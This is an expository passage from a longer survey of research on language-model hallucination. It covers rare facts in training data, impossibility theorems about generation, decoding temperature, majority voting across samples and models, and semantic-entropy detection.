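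Researchers trained two open-weight models, from OpenAI and Google, to propose the formula of a material with given properties, and tested them on materials catalogued after the training data ended. They defined a singleton as a combination of chemical elements that occurred only once in the training set. Models trained on sets with a higher share of singletons identified more of the new materials. On unseen materials from the same period as the training data, these models made both correct and false proposals more often. When the researchers repeated the second stage of training three or five times, calibration worsened most for models trained on sets with many singletons, and these models no longer identified more of the new materials than the others did.

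A proposal counted as correct only if it matched the recorded material exactly, so some of the "false" ones may have been chemically sound. Still, the results suggest that producing unseen statements is not a fault in itself, though it is a serious one with birthdays, where 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

### Facts that occur only a few times

Unlike the model in the birthday example, real networks don't remember everything they have read, so they also make mistakes on facts that appear only rarely in the corpus. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) provides the best-known early evidence. For each of many thousands of trivia questions, the researchers counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter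 model, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and over 55% when there were around 10,000.

The document count overstates how often the answer appeared in a model's training data. When the researchers read a sample of 300 documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question, so ten documents may contain only three or four statements of the fact.

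On a second set of questions, people with access to the relevant text did best on those with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't simply harder. To test the cause directly, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, then trained another after deleting every document relevant to a sample of the questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on those with few, because the original model had already done badly on them.

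They estimated from the trend that a model would need around a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. The estimate is extrapolated from the models and training methods of 2022 and is now of historical interest. The trend itself agrees with the later finding by Gu and colleagues that a network with limited capacity does not store facts below a certain frequency. It may also explain the invented references, which the theorems do not.

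Users face these failures in addition to the ones the theorems describe. A fact that appears once in the corpus counts as known in the theorems, but a real model may handle it much like a fact that never appeared.

### Giving up calibration

The theorems apply only to roughly calibrated models, but whether making a model less calibrated avoids errors depends on how it is done. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, keep Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions but drop calibration. They consider only how often a model makes statements that are absent from its training data. If unseen truths are rare and nothing distinguishes them from unseen falsehoods, almost all of these statements will be false on average, whether the model spreads its guesses widely or concentrates them on a few.

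In the birthday example, the model could give 1 January for all 200 missing people. It would then be badly calibrated, and the bound would fall to about zero, but it would still be wrong nearly 20% of the time. More training data would reduce the number of missing people but would not improve guesses about those who remain. Das and Srivastava conclude that within this framework a model can avoid hallucination entirely only by never going beyond its data. They add that feedback on whether outputs are true, which the framework leaves out, might allow a model to make new statements with fewer errors.

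The other way to avoid errors is to abstain. Suppose the model answers "I don't know" for the 200 missing people and gives the memorised date for the other 800, so it never errs. Under the theorem, which measures agreement with the training text, this model is miscalibrated by 20 percentage points because it declines to answer 20% of the time and the writers of the corpus never did. Yet its confidence in its answers could be perfectly accurate, since it gives the 800 dates with full confidence and all of them are right.

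Pretraining does not reward such behaviour, so it has to come from a later stage. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala says that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. Kalai and Vempala reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, a 2023 model, which was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after pretraining and less so after post-training. This shows that a finished assistant need not have the property that the proof requires, although the test does not directly measure the calibration in their theorem.

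## What the impossibility theorems prove

Kalai and Vempala's bound covers facts missing from the corpus, and a model can avoid it by abstaining. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) cites another theorem as proof that hallucination is inevitable for every language model, whatever its design, training data or prompts. If this holds for ordinary factual questions, premise 5 is true and how common each claim is in the training data hardly matters.

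### A truth chosen to contradict the model

The theorem comes from *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024), which replaces the real world with a function f that gives exactly one correct answer to every question. The paper defines a language model as any computer program that eventually answers every question. The model trains on questions paired with their correct answers, and it counts as hallucinating if, at every stage of training, it answers at least one question differently from f.

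The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose three models each answer three yes-or-no questions. Model 1 answers yes to the first question, model 2 answers no to the second, and model 3 answers yes to the third. If the correct answers are no, yes and no, each model is wrong at least once, however well it does on the other questions. The construction also works for an infinite list of models, because there are infinitely many questions too. Each stage of a model's training counts as a separate entry in the list.

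Xu and colleagues then go further by defining the correct answer to question 50 to differ from the answers of all the first 50 models. In general, the correct answer to question n differs from the answers of the first n models. Model 50 is therefore wrong on question 50 and on every later question.

The proof doesn't depend on which claims appear in the training texts or how often they appear. It shows that for every model there is some possible set of facts on which the model fails. A complete table of the world's capitals also counts as a program in the proof. It gets every capital right and would fail only in a world with different capitals. Xu and colleagues conclude that hallucination can't be eliminated in the real world, because their formal world is part of it, but this doesn't show that errors are unavoidable on any particular class of questions. They acknowledge that the theorem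 does not explain errors on problems within a model's computational abilities, which presumably include recalling the height of a mountain.

The theorem is more informative about models that people use to solve every kind of problem. For example, there are 2ⁿ strings of n letters that use only A and B, so a model whose running time grows more slowly than that cannot list them all once n is large, however much text it was trained on.

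Xu and colleagues also mention two exceptions to their theorem. A model that never answers does not hallucinate, although their formal definition would count "I don't know" as an error unless that is also the output of f. The theorem also does not apply to a model that gets information about f from a source other than training examples, such as a database.

### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

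Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept this theorem and even strengthen it, by constructing a single truth that makes every model fail on infinitely many questions. But they argue that the number of such questions has no practical importance. They measure the hallucination probability instead:

Pr(h(S) ∉ F(S)),

where S is a question drawn at random from those that users ask, h(S) is the model's answer and F(S) is the set of acceptable answers. They prove that some training method brings this probability as close to zero as desired, whatever the truth and whatever users ask, given enough correct examples drawn from the same questions.

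The two theorems are compatible because an infinite set of questions can have a very small total probability. Suppose users ask question i with probability 1/2ⁱ, so they ask question 1 half the time and question 2 a quarter of the time. A model that is right on the first twenty questions and wrong on all the rest is wrong on infinitely many, but users see an error less than once in a million questions.

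The training method in the proof is rote memorisation, in which the program stores every question with its answer and returns an empty string for anything else. The data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues show that no method can do much better without further assumptions about language. Their result therefore rules out computability as an explanation for everyday errors, but it does not show that a real network will reach a low error rate on a real corpus.

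The theorem assumes that every training answer is acceptable, but they note that the reasoning essentially works if only the most frequent answer to each question is acceptable. They leave out the proof, but a program that memorises the most common answer to each question illustrates the idea. Suppose each text has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and all the wrong texts agree. The wrong answer then outnumbers the right one among 5 texts with a probability of 0.9%, and among 15 texts with a probability of about 1 in 30,000. More text therefore makes the program less likely to output the minority falsehood, whereas the frequency argument predicts a steady 10%. The results differ because the program always gives the most common answer, while premise 3 assumes that the answer is drawn at random.

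### Generation in the limit

Memorisation can only repeat answers, whereas *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) studies when a learner can produce new valid statements from examples alone. In the paper's game, an adversary and a generator both know a possibly infinite list of languages, each an infinite set of strings. The adversary secretly picks one language as the target and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, but must eventually reveal each of them. After each example, the generator produces a string that the adversary has not yet revealed, and is never told whether it belongs to the target. The generator succeeds if it makes only finitely many mistakes. The target can stand for the set of true statements, and the other languages for other ways the world might be.

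Suppose the list contains the whole numbers, the multiples of 4 and the even numbers, in that order, and the target is the even numbers. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, explain why a generator fails if it assumes that the target is the first language on the list that fits the examples. Every even number is also a whole number, so no example ever rules out the first language, and the generator may go on producing odd numbers forever.

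Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm avoids this problem. As *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes it, in round n the algorithm goes through the first n languages and keeps each one that fits the examples and lies inside all those it has already kept. It then produces a string from the last language it kept. If the adversary starts with 4, 8 and 12, the algorithm keeps the whole numbers and the multiples of 4 in the third round, and might produce 16. It doesn't keep the even numbers, because they don't all lie inside the multiples of 4. When the adversary reveals 6, the multiples of 4 no longer fit, the even numbers replace them, and every later output is even.

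In general, each language ahead of the target on the list either contains the target or eventually conflicts with an example. Once all the conflicting languages have been ruled out, the algorithm always keeps the target. Any language it keeps further down the list lies inside the target, so its output is valid. This works for every countable collection, meaning any collection whose languages can be numbered first, second, third and so on.

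The result surprised researchers because a slightly different task, identifying the target, is usually impossible. Li, Raman and Tewari (2024), in *Generation through the lens of learning theory*, contrast the result with E. Mark Gold's 1967 proof that no algorithm can identify the target in general, even for some simple families of languages. Suppose the target is either the set of all whole numbers or that set with one number removed. If 7 has not appeared after a million examples, the target may exclude it, or the adversary may present it later. The generator can avoid the problem by never producing 7.

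### Valid output against broad coverage

A generator can succeed in this game and still be useless. When the target language is English, it could output only "I generated 1", "I generated 2" and so on. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm has a similar weakness, which researchers call mode collapse, because it may draw on ever smaller parts of the target language.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas therefore added a requirement of breadth. The strictest form requires the generator to eventually be able to produce every unseen string of the target and no others. In the example with the missing number, the generator risks invalid output if it includes 7 and incomplete coverage if it leaves 7 out. A generator that always got this right would have identified the target, which Gold showed is impossible in general. Charikar and Pabbaraju independently studied the same trade-off in *Exploring Facets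 of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024).

A generator can do better if it only has to cover a fraction of the target. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) report that for countable collections, an algorithm can guarantee covering half of the target, counting all the strings it ever produces. It cannot guarantee more because the adversary may reveal the other half first, and the generator is not allowed to repeat examples.

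For a language model, the trade-off resembles the one between errors and coverage. The theorem doesn't rule out a model that outputs only true statements, but in many collections such a model must omit some true statements.

### When some of the examples are false

All the examples so far were valid, unlike the text in a web corpus. Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2025), in *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination*, let the adversary insert false examples and withhold true ones. Their theorem is the formal result closest to the frequency argument, because it concerns the share of false examples that a generator can tolerate. They define the noise rate of a language L after n examples as

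R(L) = (number of the first n examples that lie outside L) / n.

The target's noise rate can tend to zero even if the adversary never stops inserting false examples. If it inserts one in each of rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the first million rounds contain only 20 false examples.

Mehrotra and colleagues prove that generation remains possible for every countable collection if the noise rate tends to zero. This holds even if the adversary withholds infinitely many true strings, as long as infinitely many remain. If the noise rate can stay at some constant above zero, however small, there are collections for which every generator fails.

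The algorithm for the first case allows each language some contradicting examples, since those examples may be false. The allowed noise rate is a quarter for the first language on the list, an eighth for the second, a sixteenth for the third and so on. Whenever a language's noise rate exceeds its allowance, the language moves down a ranking. The target and the languages that remain above it eventually stay within their allowances and stop falling. Their allowances add up to at most a half, so at least half of all the examples belong to every one of these languages. The algorithm can therefore always find new strings that belong to all of them, including the target.

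A constant noise rate can make this impossible. In the simplest case, the adversary alternates between examples from two languages that have no strings in common. Half of the examples are false whichever language is the target, and the generator can't determine which half.

Lower noise rates can have the same effect when there are more candidates. Suppose a stream of texts covers ten questions equally, with endlessly many sentences about each, and all the texts on any one question agree. The generator is told only that up to 10% of the texts may be false. The false texts could then be all those on any one of the ten questions, which gives ten possible worlds. No sentence about these questions is true in all ten, so the generator cannot output one that is guaranteed to be true.

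In this example, the generator can limit its error rate to 10% by answering the questions in turn, because it is then wrong one time in ten whichever world is real. No strategy can guarantee a lower rate, because every sentence is false in at least one world. The frequency argument predicts the same 10% rate.

But a constant 10% share of false claims doesn't force any errors in the frequency argument's usual example. Suppose nine texts in ten give Mount Bartle Frere's height as 1,611 metres, the rest give 1,622, and the generator is designed for data in which at most 10% of the texts are false. If the true height were 1,622 metres, 90% of the texts would be false, which is over the limit. So the height must be 1,611 metres, and the generator can give it every time.

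Mehrotra and colleagues find the exact condition that separates these cases. When the noise rate can be as high as c, generation is possible if and only if languages that all fit the same stream with a noise rate of at most c always share infinitely many strings. A collection of fewer than 1/c languages always meets this condition, because each language that fits the stream excludes at most a fraction c of it, so together they cannot exclude all of it.

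### Contamination, coverage and the order of examples

Broad coverage is possible only with much less contamination. Suppose the target is either the whole numbers or the primes, and the adversary reveals a non-prime in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and a prime in every other round. The non-primes are rare false examples if the target is the primes, but true examples if it is the whole numbers. The generator can't tell which, so it can only be sure of valid output if it keeps to primes, which make up a vanishing fraction of the whole numbers. Its coverage can therefore be zero even though the noise rate tends to zero. But if the adversary inserts or withholds only finitely many examples, the generator can eventually cover as large a fraction of the target as it could with clean data.

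A favourable order of examples restores some of the lost coverage. Mehrotra and colleagues arrange all strings in a fixed order, which one can think of as running from easy to hard. From some round onwards, any true example the adversary reveals in round n must be among the first M × n strings of the target. If M is 10, the adversary can no longer list only the primes when the target is the whole numbers, because the nth prime is greater than 10n once n passes about 6,500. A generator that sees the stream of primes can therefore infer that the target is the primes.

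Under this restriction, the generator can produce valid output from nearly 1/M of the target for every countable collection, as long as the noise rate tends to zero. With a constant noise rate, it still fails on some collections. The team compares the restriction to curriculum learning, which means training a model on easier material first, and suggests that this practice may help models handle contaminated data. The theorem makes this plausible, but it would still need to be tested on real models.

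### Is a web corpus like the adversary?

The adversary chooses false examples, and their order, to do as much damage as possible. Most people who publish a mistake aren't trying to do this, and unrelated mistakes rarely describe a consistent alternative world. A single false rule also competed with the truth more strongly than random errors did in Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter model. An outdated figure that many sites have copied is closer to what the adversary would choose.

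The game also leaves out information that real text contains. In the formal definition, each string appears exactly once and has no author or date. A model trained on the web can use repetition, style and a source's agreement with other texts, as the experiments with invented biographies showed. The ten worlds in the earlier example look alike only because the generator has no such cues.

In other respects the game is too easy. The generator is given every candidate language in advance, has unlimited time, and may make any finite number of mistakes before it succeeds. It can also produce true sentences on any subject, whereas a user who asks for a mountain's height needs a true sentence about that height.

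Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas found that breadth was no easier to achieve when examples were drawn at random from a fixed distribution than when an adversary chose them.

We cannot tell from a finite corpus whether the web's noise rate tends to zero or stays constant. The constant case seems more realistic, because there is no obvious reason why the share of false statements should shrink as developers collect more text. In that case, the theorem does not determine the outcome unless we also know which false accounts of the world fit the corpus as well as the true one does.

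### Hallucination rates in the limit

In the original game, a generator fails if it never stops making errors, even if it makes only one every billion rounds. Panigrahi and colleagues relax this standard and ask what share of rounds must be wrong in the long run when all the examples are true.

One construction uses a tree in which every branch splits in two. The box on the first level holds one string, each box on the second level holds two, and so on. A target language consists of all the boxes along one endless path. Once the adversary reveals one string from a box, the generator can infer that the rest of the box is valid too. But when the adversary reveals the last string in a box, the generator has to guess the next branch, and the adversary can always take the other one. The generator therefore never stops making errors, but its error rate can tend to zero because the boxes keep getting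 larger. After 100 boxes there have been 5,050 rounds and at least 100 errors, or about 2%. After 1,000 boxes, the minimum error rate is about 0.2%.

For every rate above zero, up to 100%, the team constructs a collection for which that is the lowest attainable rate. In the 100% case, the target may be any infinite set of whole numbers. The adversary always reveals a number larger than any that has come up so far, so the generator is never right.

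These collections are all uncountable, so no list can contain all their languages. A collection of languages that computer programs can enumerate is countable, so Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm eventually stops making mistakes on it. The new results therefore don't imply a minimum error rate for language models. They also don't establish what error rate is attainable when some examples are false. Mehrotra and colleagues had left that question open, and it is closer to the frequency argument.

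### Novelty and hallucination

Das and Srivastava, who keep Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions, also put a number on how many of a model's new statements are false. They call the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data its innovation rate, and show that this rate almost determines whether the model hallucinates. Let K be the largest possible number of true statements and U the number of statements missing from the corpus. For any δ between K/U and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

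hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(δU)).

If there are at most 1,000 true statements and a billion unseen ones, then with 99% probability at least 99.99% of the model's innovation is false. Conversely, a model that hallucinates must generate a statement that is not in the corpus, because the corpus contains only true statements in this setting.

That converse fails when the corpus contains errors. A model that copies the old height of Mount Bartle Frere makes a false statement without any innovation. The near-equivalence therefore leaves out exactly the errors that the frequency argument predicts.

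Das and Srivastava also trained simple word-prediction models on 2,350 customer reviews. They counted an output as a hallucination if a human or language-model judge decided it could not be a review. The innovation rate closely tracked the hallucination rate for every judge. But text can pass as a review without being true, so the test provides little evidence about factual errors.

### Which kinds of reliability the results rule out

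| Result | Main assumptions | Conclusion | Reading of "reliable" it defeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | The truth can be any computable function, and the model must answer every question | For every model, some possible truth makes it wrong infinitely often | Infallibility on all possible problems |
| Suzuki and colleagues | Enough training examples, all with acceptable answers | The probability of error can be as small as desired | None |
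| Kleinberg and Mullainathan | True examples, a countable collection, free choice of subject | Errors eventually stop | None |
| Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas | As above, but the generator must cover the whole target | Impossible for many collections | Infallibility with full coverage |
| Mehrotra and colleagues | An adversary keeps the share of false examples constant | For some collections, no generator can be sure of ever ending its errors | Infallibility; also a low error rate where false and true examples are indistinguishable |
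| Panigrahi and colleagues | True examples, an uncountable collection | Some collections force any given error rate | A low error rate on those collections |
| Das and Srivastava | Unseen truths are rare and look like unseen falsehoods | Nearly all new statements are false | A low error rate for models that often go beyond their data |

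## What changes in decoding can and cannot do

The third premise of the frequency argument is that a model's answers are random draws from its learned distribution. This is true only under some decoding rules, and developers can change the rule without retraining the model.

### Temperature and greedy decoding

The decoding program divides the model's score for each candidate token by the temperature T before it turns the scores into probabilities. If pᵢ is the probability of candidate i at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is

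pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T).

At a temperature of 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the formula squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a true answer has a probability of 90% and its only rival has 10%, the true answer rises to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or 98.8%, and the user gets the false one about once in 80 attempts instead of once in ten. But if the true answer starts at 40% and the rival at 60%, it falls to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or 30.8%.

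As the temperature approaches zero, the likeliest candidate takes all the probability. Always choosing that candidate is known as greedy decoding.

| Probabilities at temperature 1 | True answer at 0.5 | True answer under greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| True 90%, one rival 10% | 98.8% | 100% |
| True 40%, one rival 60% | 30.8% | 0% |
| True 40%, three rivals 20% each | 57.1% | 100% |

In these simple cases, greedy decoding removes all minority falsehoods, so the third premise fails and the argument no longer predicts a steady rate of error. But greedy decoding also repeats majority falsehoods every time, so a user who asks again gets the same wrong answer. It also did not prevent the imitative falsehoods in TruthfulQA.

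The last row of the table shows that greedy decoding produces the true answer if it is more probable than any single false answer, even when the false answers are more probable combined. Scattered mistakes are therefore much less dangerous than one widely copied mistake.

Measured effects of temperature on accuracy are small. In *MemoReason* (2026), a small open-weight model answered 69.67% of factual questions correctly at temperature 0 and 69.42% at 0.5. The model may seldom divide its probability between answers, or gains on some questions may cancel losses on others. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared four temperatures in 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Temperature 0 was the most accurate in 60% of them, compared with the 25% expected by chance, but the best and worst temperatures typically differed by only about two percentage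 points. These questions were about documents supplied with the prompt, so they tested reading more than memory.

Models still make factual errors without randomness in decoding. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 recent models at temperature 0 without internet access. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. On written answers, no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness, and only about half of the legal norms the models cited were correct. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) does not treat temperature as a remedy for hallucination, since a lower setting cannot correct outdated or wrong associations the model has already learned.

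### Less randomness in longer texts

Greedy decoding can make longer text repetitive, a problem that is hard to see in short answers. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, had models continue sentences and measured the share of names and similar details that did not occur in the relevant Wikipedia article. For their largest model, with 530 billion parameters, the share was 33.3% under a common form of random sampling and 20.9% under greedy decoding. But greedy text tended to repeat itself. After a sentence about lung cancer, the model repeated the same statistic about new diagnoses until it reached the length limit. Some of the improvement may therefore come from making fewer different claims.

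The random method in this comparison, nucleus sampling, draws only from the likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total p, such as 0.9. Lee and colleagues thought that randomness does most harm late in a sentence. Many words can follow "His father", but far fewer can truthfully follow "His father is a". Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, shrinks the total as each sentence goes on:

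p_t = max(ω, p · λᵗ⁻¹),

where t is the token's position in the sentence, λ sets the rate of shrinkage and ω is a minimum. With p and λ at 0.9 and ω at 0.3, the total is 0.9 for the first token, 0.59 for the fifth and 0.3 from the twelfth onwards. It returns to 0.9 when a new sentence begins.

In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, this method gave an error share of 42.1%, close to the 39.9% of greedy decoding and well below the 52.4% of ordinary nucleus sampling. Its repetition rate was 7%, against 33% for greedy decoding. These models are old, but the largest one still made familiar kinds of errors under greedy decoding. For example, it credited the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman instead of Nicholas Sparks, another American author of similar books. Reducing randomness can't correct an error like this when the model gives the wrong name the highest probability.

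### When wording changes the winner

The probabilities a decoding rule uses depend on the whole prompt. If a change of wording lowers the probability of the true answer from 52% to 48%, and there is only one alternative, random sampling becomes wrong slightly more often, but greedy decoding goes from always right to always wrong. Including an irrelevant bank balance in the prompt had this effect on GPT-4o's answer about the height of Mount Bartle Frere. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) therefore separates errors that persist under every equivalent wording of a question from errors that at least one other wording corrects.

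The wording of the answer matters too, because greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, which may not lead to the most probable claim. Suppose the true answer has three phrasings with a probability of 20% each, a false answer has one phrasing with a probability of 40%, and all four begin with different tokens. Random sampling gives the true answer 60% of the time, but greedy decoding always gives the false one. Even lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the true answer's share to 43%.

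Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) found this problem in *Surface Form Competition* when they used probabilities to choose between listed answers. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When the researchers replaced "USA" with the rarer "U.S. of A.", "Canada" had the higher probability. Most of the probability for the right country was now on strings outside the list, although the model's estimate of which country has more people had not changed.

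*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that unlisted phrasings cannot change which listed answer wins if their combined probability is smaller than the gap between the top two listed answers. For instance, if those two have 50% and 30%, unlisted phrasings with a combined probability of 15% make no difference. When the gap is smaller than the combined probability, one remedy is to sample several complete answers, group them by meaning and count the answers in each group.

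### The jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet analysed majority voting in 1785. If each of n voters is right with probability p, independently of the others, and n is odd, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. With 25 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 85% of the time. With 25 voters who are each right 40% of the time, it is right only 15% of the time. At 90%, the usual case in the frequency argument, the majority is wrong less than once in a million votes.

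The self-consistency technique applies the theorem to a single model by sampling several answers to a question and taking the most common one. The samples are independent draws from the model's distribution for that question, so the theorem holds, but p must be the probability of a right answer to that particular question. The model's average score across questions can be a misleading estimate of p.

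Three hypothetical models are each right 60% of the time on average. The first has a 60% chance of being right on every question, and voting with 25 samples raises its score to 85%. The second is always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, so voting changes nothing. The third has an 80% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 40% chance on the other half. Voting makes it almost perfect on the first half but right only 15% of the time on the second, so its overall score drops to 58%.

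Repeated sampling, like a lower temperature, favors the answer the model is already most likely to give. It has the advantage of counting answers by meaning after the model has finished reasoning.

### A chess model that outplayed its teachers

A model trained to imitate people can outperform all of them if it samples at a low temperature. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved that under their assumptions it cannot do so at temperature 1. The ideal model then imitates a randomly chosen expert at each step, so its expected performance is the average of theirs.

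Suppose three chess players each know the best move in a different third of all positions and otherwise pick at random from ten moves. Each finds the best move 40% of the time. A model that has learned their combined habits gives the best move a 40% probability in every position, because one player knows it and the other two sometimes pick it by chance. The other nine moves get less than 7% each. Greedy decoding therefore plays the best move every time.

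To test the idea, the team trained models with 50 million parameters on chess games from Lichess, using only players rated below a set limit. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature close to zero. Most of the improvement came from a few positions where a good move mattered a great deal.

A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. A vote removes errors only where the voters make different ones, and Zhang and colleagues think the better players' moves were too similar. Their measurements of common positions do show less variety in that group. They also stress that the method removes noise from existing skill and does not find moves that are beyond all human experts.

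This shows that a model need not repeat its sources' mistakes as often as they make them. The result carries over to facts when sources make different mistakes, but not when many websites have copied the same outdated number.

### Polls of models that share their errors

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested voting on questions that cannot be settled by running a program or checking a proof. They drew 25 samples from each of five open-weight models at every setting. All questions had two possible answers and covered reading knowledge, common sense, expert subjects and events after the models' training.

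The team compared five voting rules: simple majority, the most confident answer, votes weighted by confidence, votes weighted by how popular the model expected each answer to be, and "surprisingly popular". The last rule picks the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted.

That rule can find the correct answer even when most voters reject it. For example, 80% of a crowd may think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect 95% to agree with them. The other 20% know that it is Harrisburg but expect 80% to say Philadelphia. The average prediction for Philadelphia is then 92%, but it gets only 80% of the votes, so the rule picks Harrisburg.

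None of the five rules consistently beat a single sample. On BoolQ, a set of factual questions, majority voting raised one model's accuracy from 74.0% to 79.9% but left three others almost unchanged. On 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, it lowered one model's accuracy from 28.2% to 25.1%. On questions about future events, every rule did about as well as a coin toss. Each set had at most 100 questions, so the experiment could have missed a consistent gain of a few points.

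The surprisingly popular rule needs an informed minority that predicts that the majority will be wrong, and the models rarely provided one. On the expert questions, choosing the opposite of the rule's answer would have been right 80% of the time.

Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1, which makes sampling more random, changed a model's most common answer in only 2.9% of cases. When several different models got a problem wrong in a set of mathematics problems, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Some pairs of models also tended to choose the same letter from A to D after reading a string of random characters, although no letter was correct. Shared facts in the training data therefore can't explain all of the agreement between models.

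### When a panel of models helps

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports a clear success for voting. One model wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem, and four models from different developers then solved the problem separately. The method chose the candidate that matched the panel's most common answer. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, it found 17 correct solutions, compared with 11 for self-consistency. No method could have found more among those candidates. On graduate-level science questions, the panel scored 35.9% against 33.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

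Liu measured how strongly errors were correlated, on a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. The figure was 0.68 for repeated samples from one model, 0.52 for models of the same family and 0.47 for models from different families. The remaining correlation is still large, but in competition mathematics even models that fail on the same problem usually arrive at different wrong numbers. No vote can detect an error when all the models agree on the same wrong answer. Liu calls the rate of such cases the shared-error floor:

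floor = sᴹ · E[(1 − p)ᴹ],

where M is the number of models, p is their chance of being right on a given question, E averages over questions, and s is the probability that a model, when wrong, gives the most tempting wrong answer. With four models that each err on 20% of questions and an s of one half, the floor is 0.01% if their errors are independent. If the same questions defeat all four, it is 1.25%, and if they also always fall for the same wrong answer, it is 20%.

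The measured floor was zero on the competition problems, 3.0% on the science questions and 14.3% on a broad test of knowledge. The panel's unanimous answers were right 99.5% of the time on a set of 500 mathematics problems, but only 70.2% on the knowledge test. The panel's overall scores on the science and knowledge tests were low for models of this generation, so the exact floors may not apply to ordinary use.

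Voting helps when the true answer gets more votes than any single false answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue instead that it helps in fields with an outside check and not in fields without one. But Liu's panel had no outside check and still did well on mathematics. The two-answer format also explains some of the difference in results. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call this format the most favourable setting for voting, but every wrong vote on a yes-or-no question goes to the same answer. A true answer with 40% of the votes must therefore lose on a yes-or-no question, though it can easily win on a numerical question where the wrong votes are scattered across many numbers.

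Stronger models don't necessarily make better panels. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. They converted the average correlation ρ between n models' errors into an equivalent number of independent voters:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ten voters, made by giving five small models two styles of prompt each, had a ρ of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent voters. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had a ρ of 0.56 and were equivalent to 1.4. These three averaged 92% accuracy, and their majority vote reached 93.3%. The formula measures how much evidence the votes contain and does not predict how often the majority is right. Adding weaker models to a larger group of leading ones doubled the equivalent number of independent voters, but the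 mixed panel's majority vote was 91.5% accurate, lower than that of the three leading models.

### Semantic entropy

Disagreement can also serve as a warning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample about ten answers to a question and use a language model to group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. The semantic entropy is then

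H = −Σ P(c) ln P(c),

where P(c) is the probability of meaning c, which one can estimate from its share of the samples. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings give 2.30. A system can then decline questions whose entropy is above some threshold.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on 30 combinations of models and question sets. They measured how often a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, where guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that treats every phrasing as a separate answer.

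Semantic entropy is well suited to the errors that Kalai and Vempala's theorem predicts. A model that hasn't learned a birthday tends to give different dates, as DeepSeek-V3 did for Kalai's. The method can also flag a contested fact if the model divides its probability between two answers. But if nine samples out of ten agree, the entropy is 0.325 whether their answer is true or false. If all ten agree, it is zero, even if the answer is false. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not help with such consistent errors.

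Later work suggests that these errors are common. *Semantic Energy* (2025) found that in some datasets, nearly half of the answers on which all samples agreed were wrong. Changing the temperature does not easily solve the problem. *HACK* (2025) found that confident errors were more common at temperature 0.5 than at 1, as one would expect if a lower temperature hides disagreement. Higher temperatures spread the answers over more meanings, but *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) found that this did not consistently improve error detection, because some of the added variety was unrelated to the errors.

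### Using the model's inner layers

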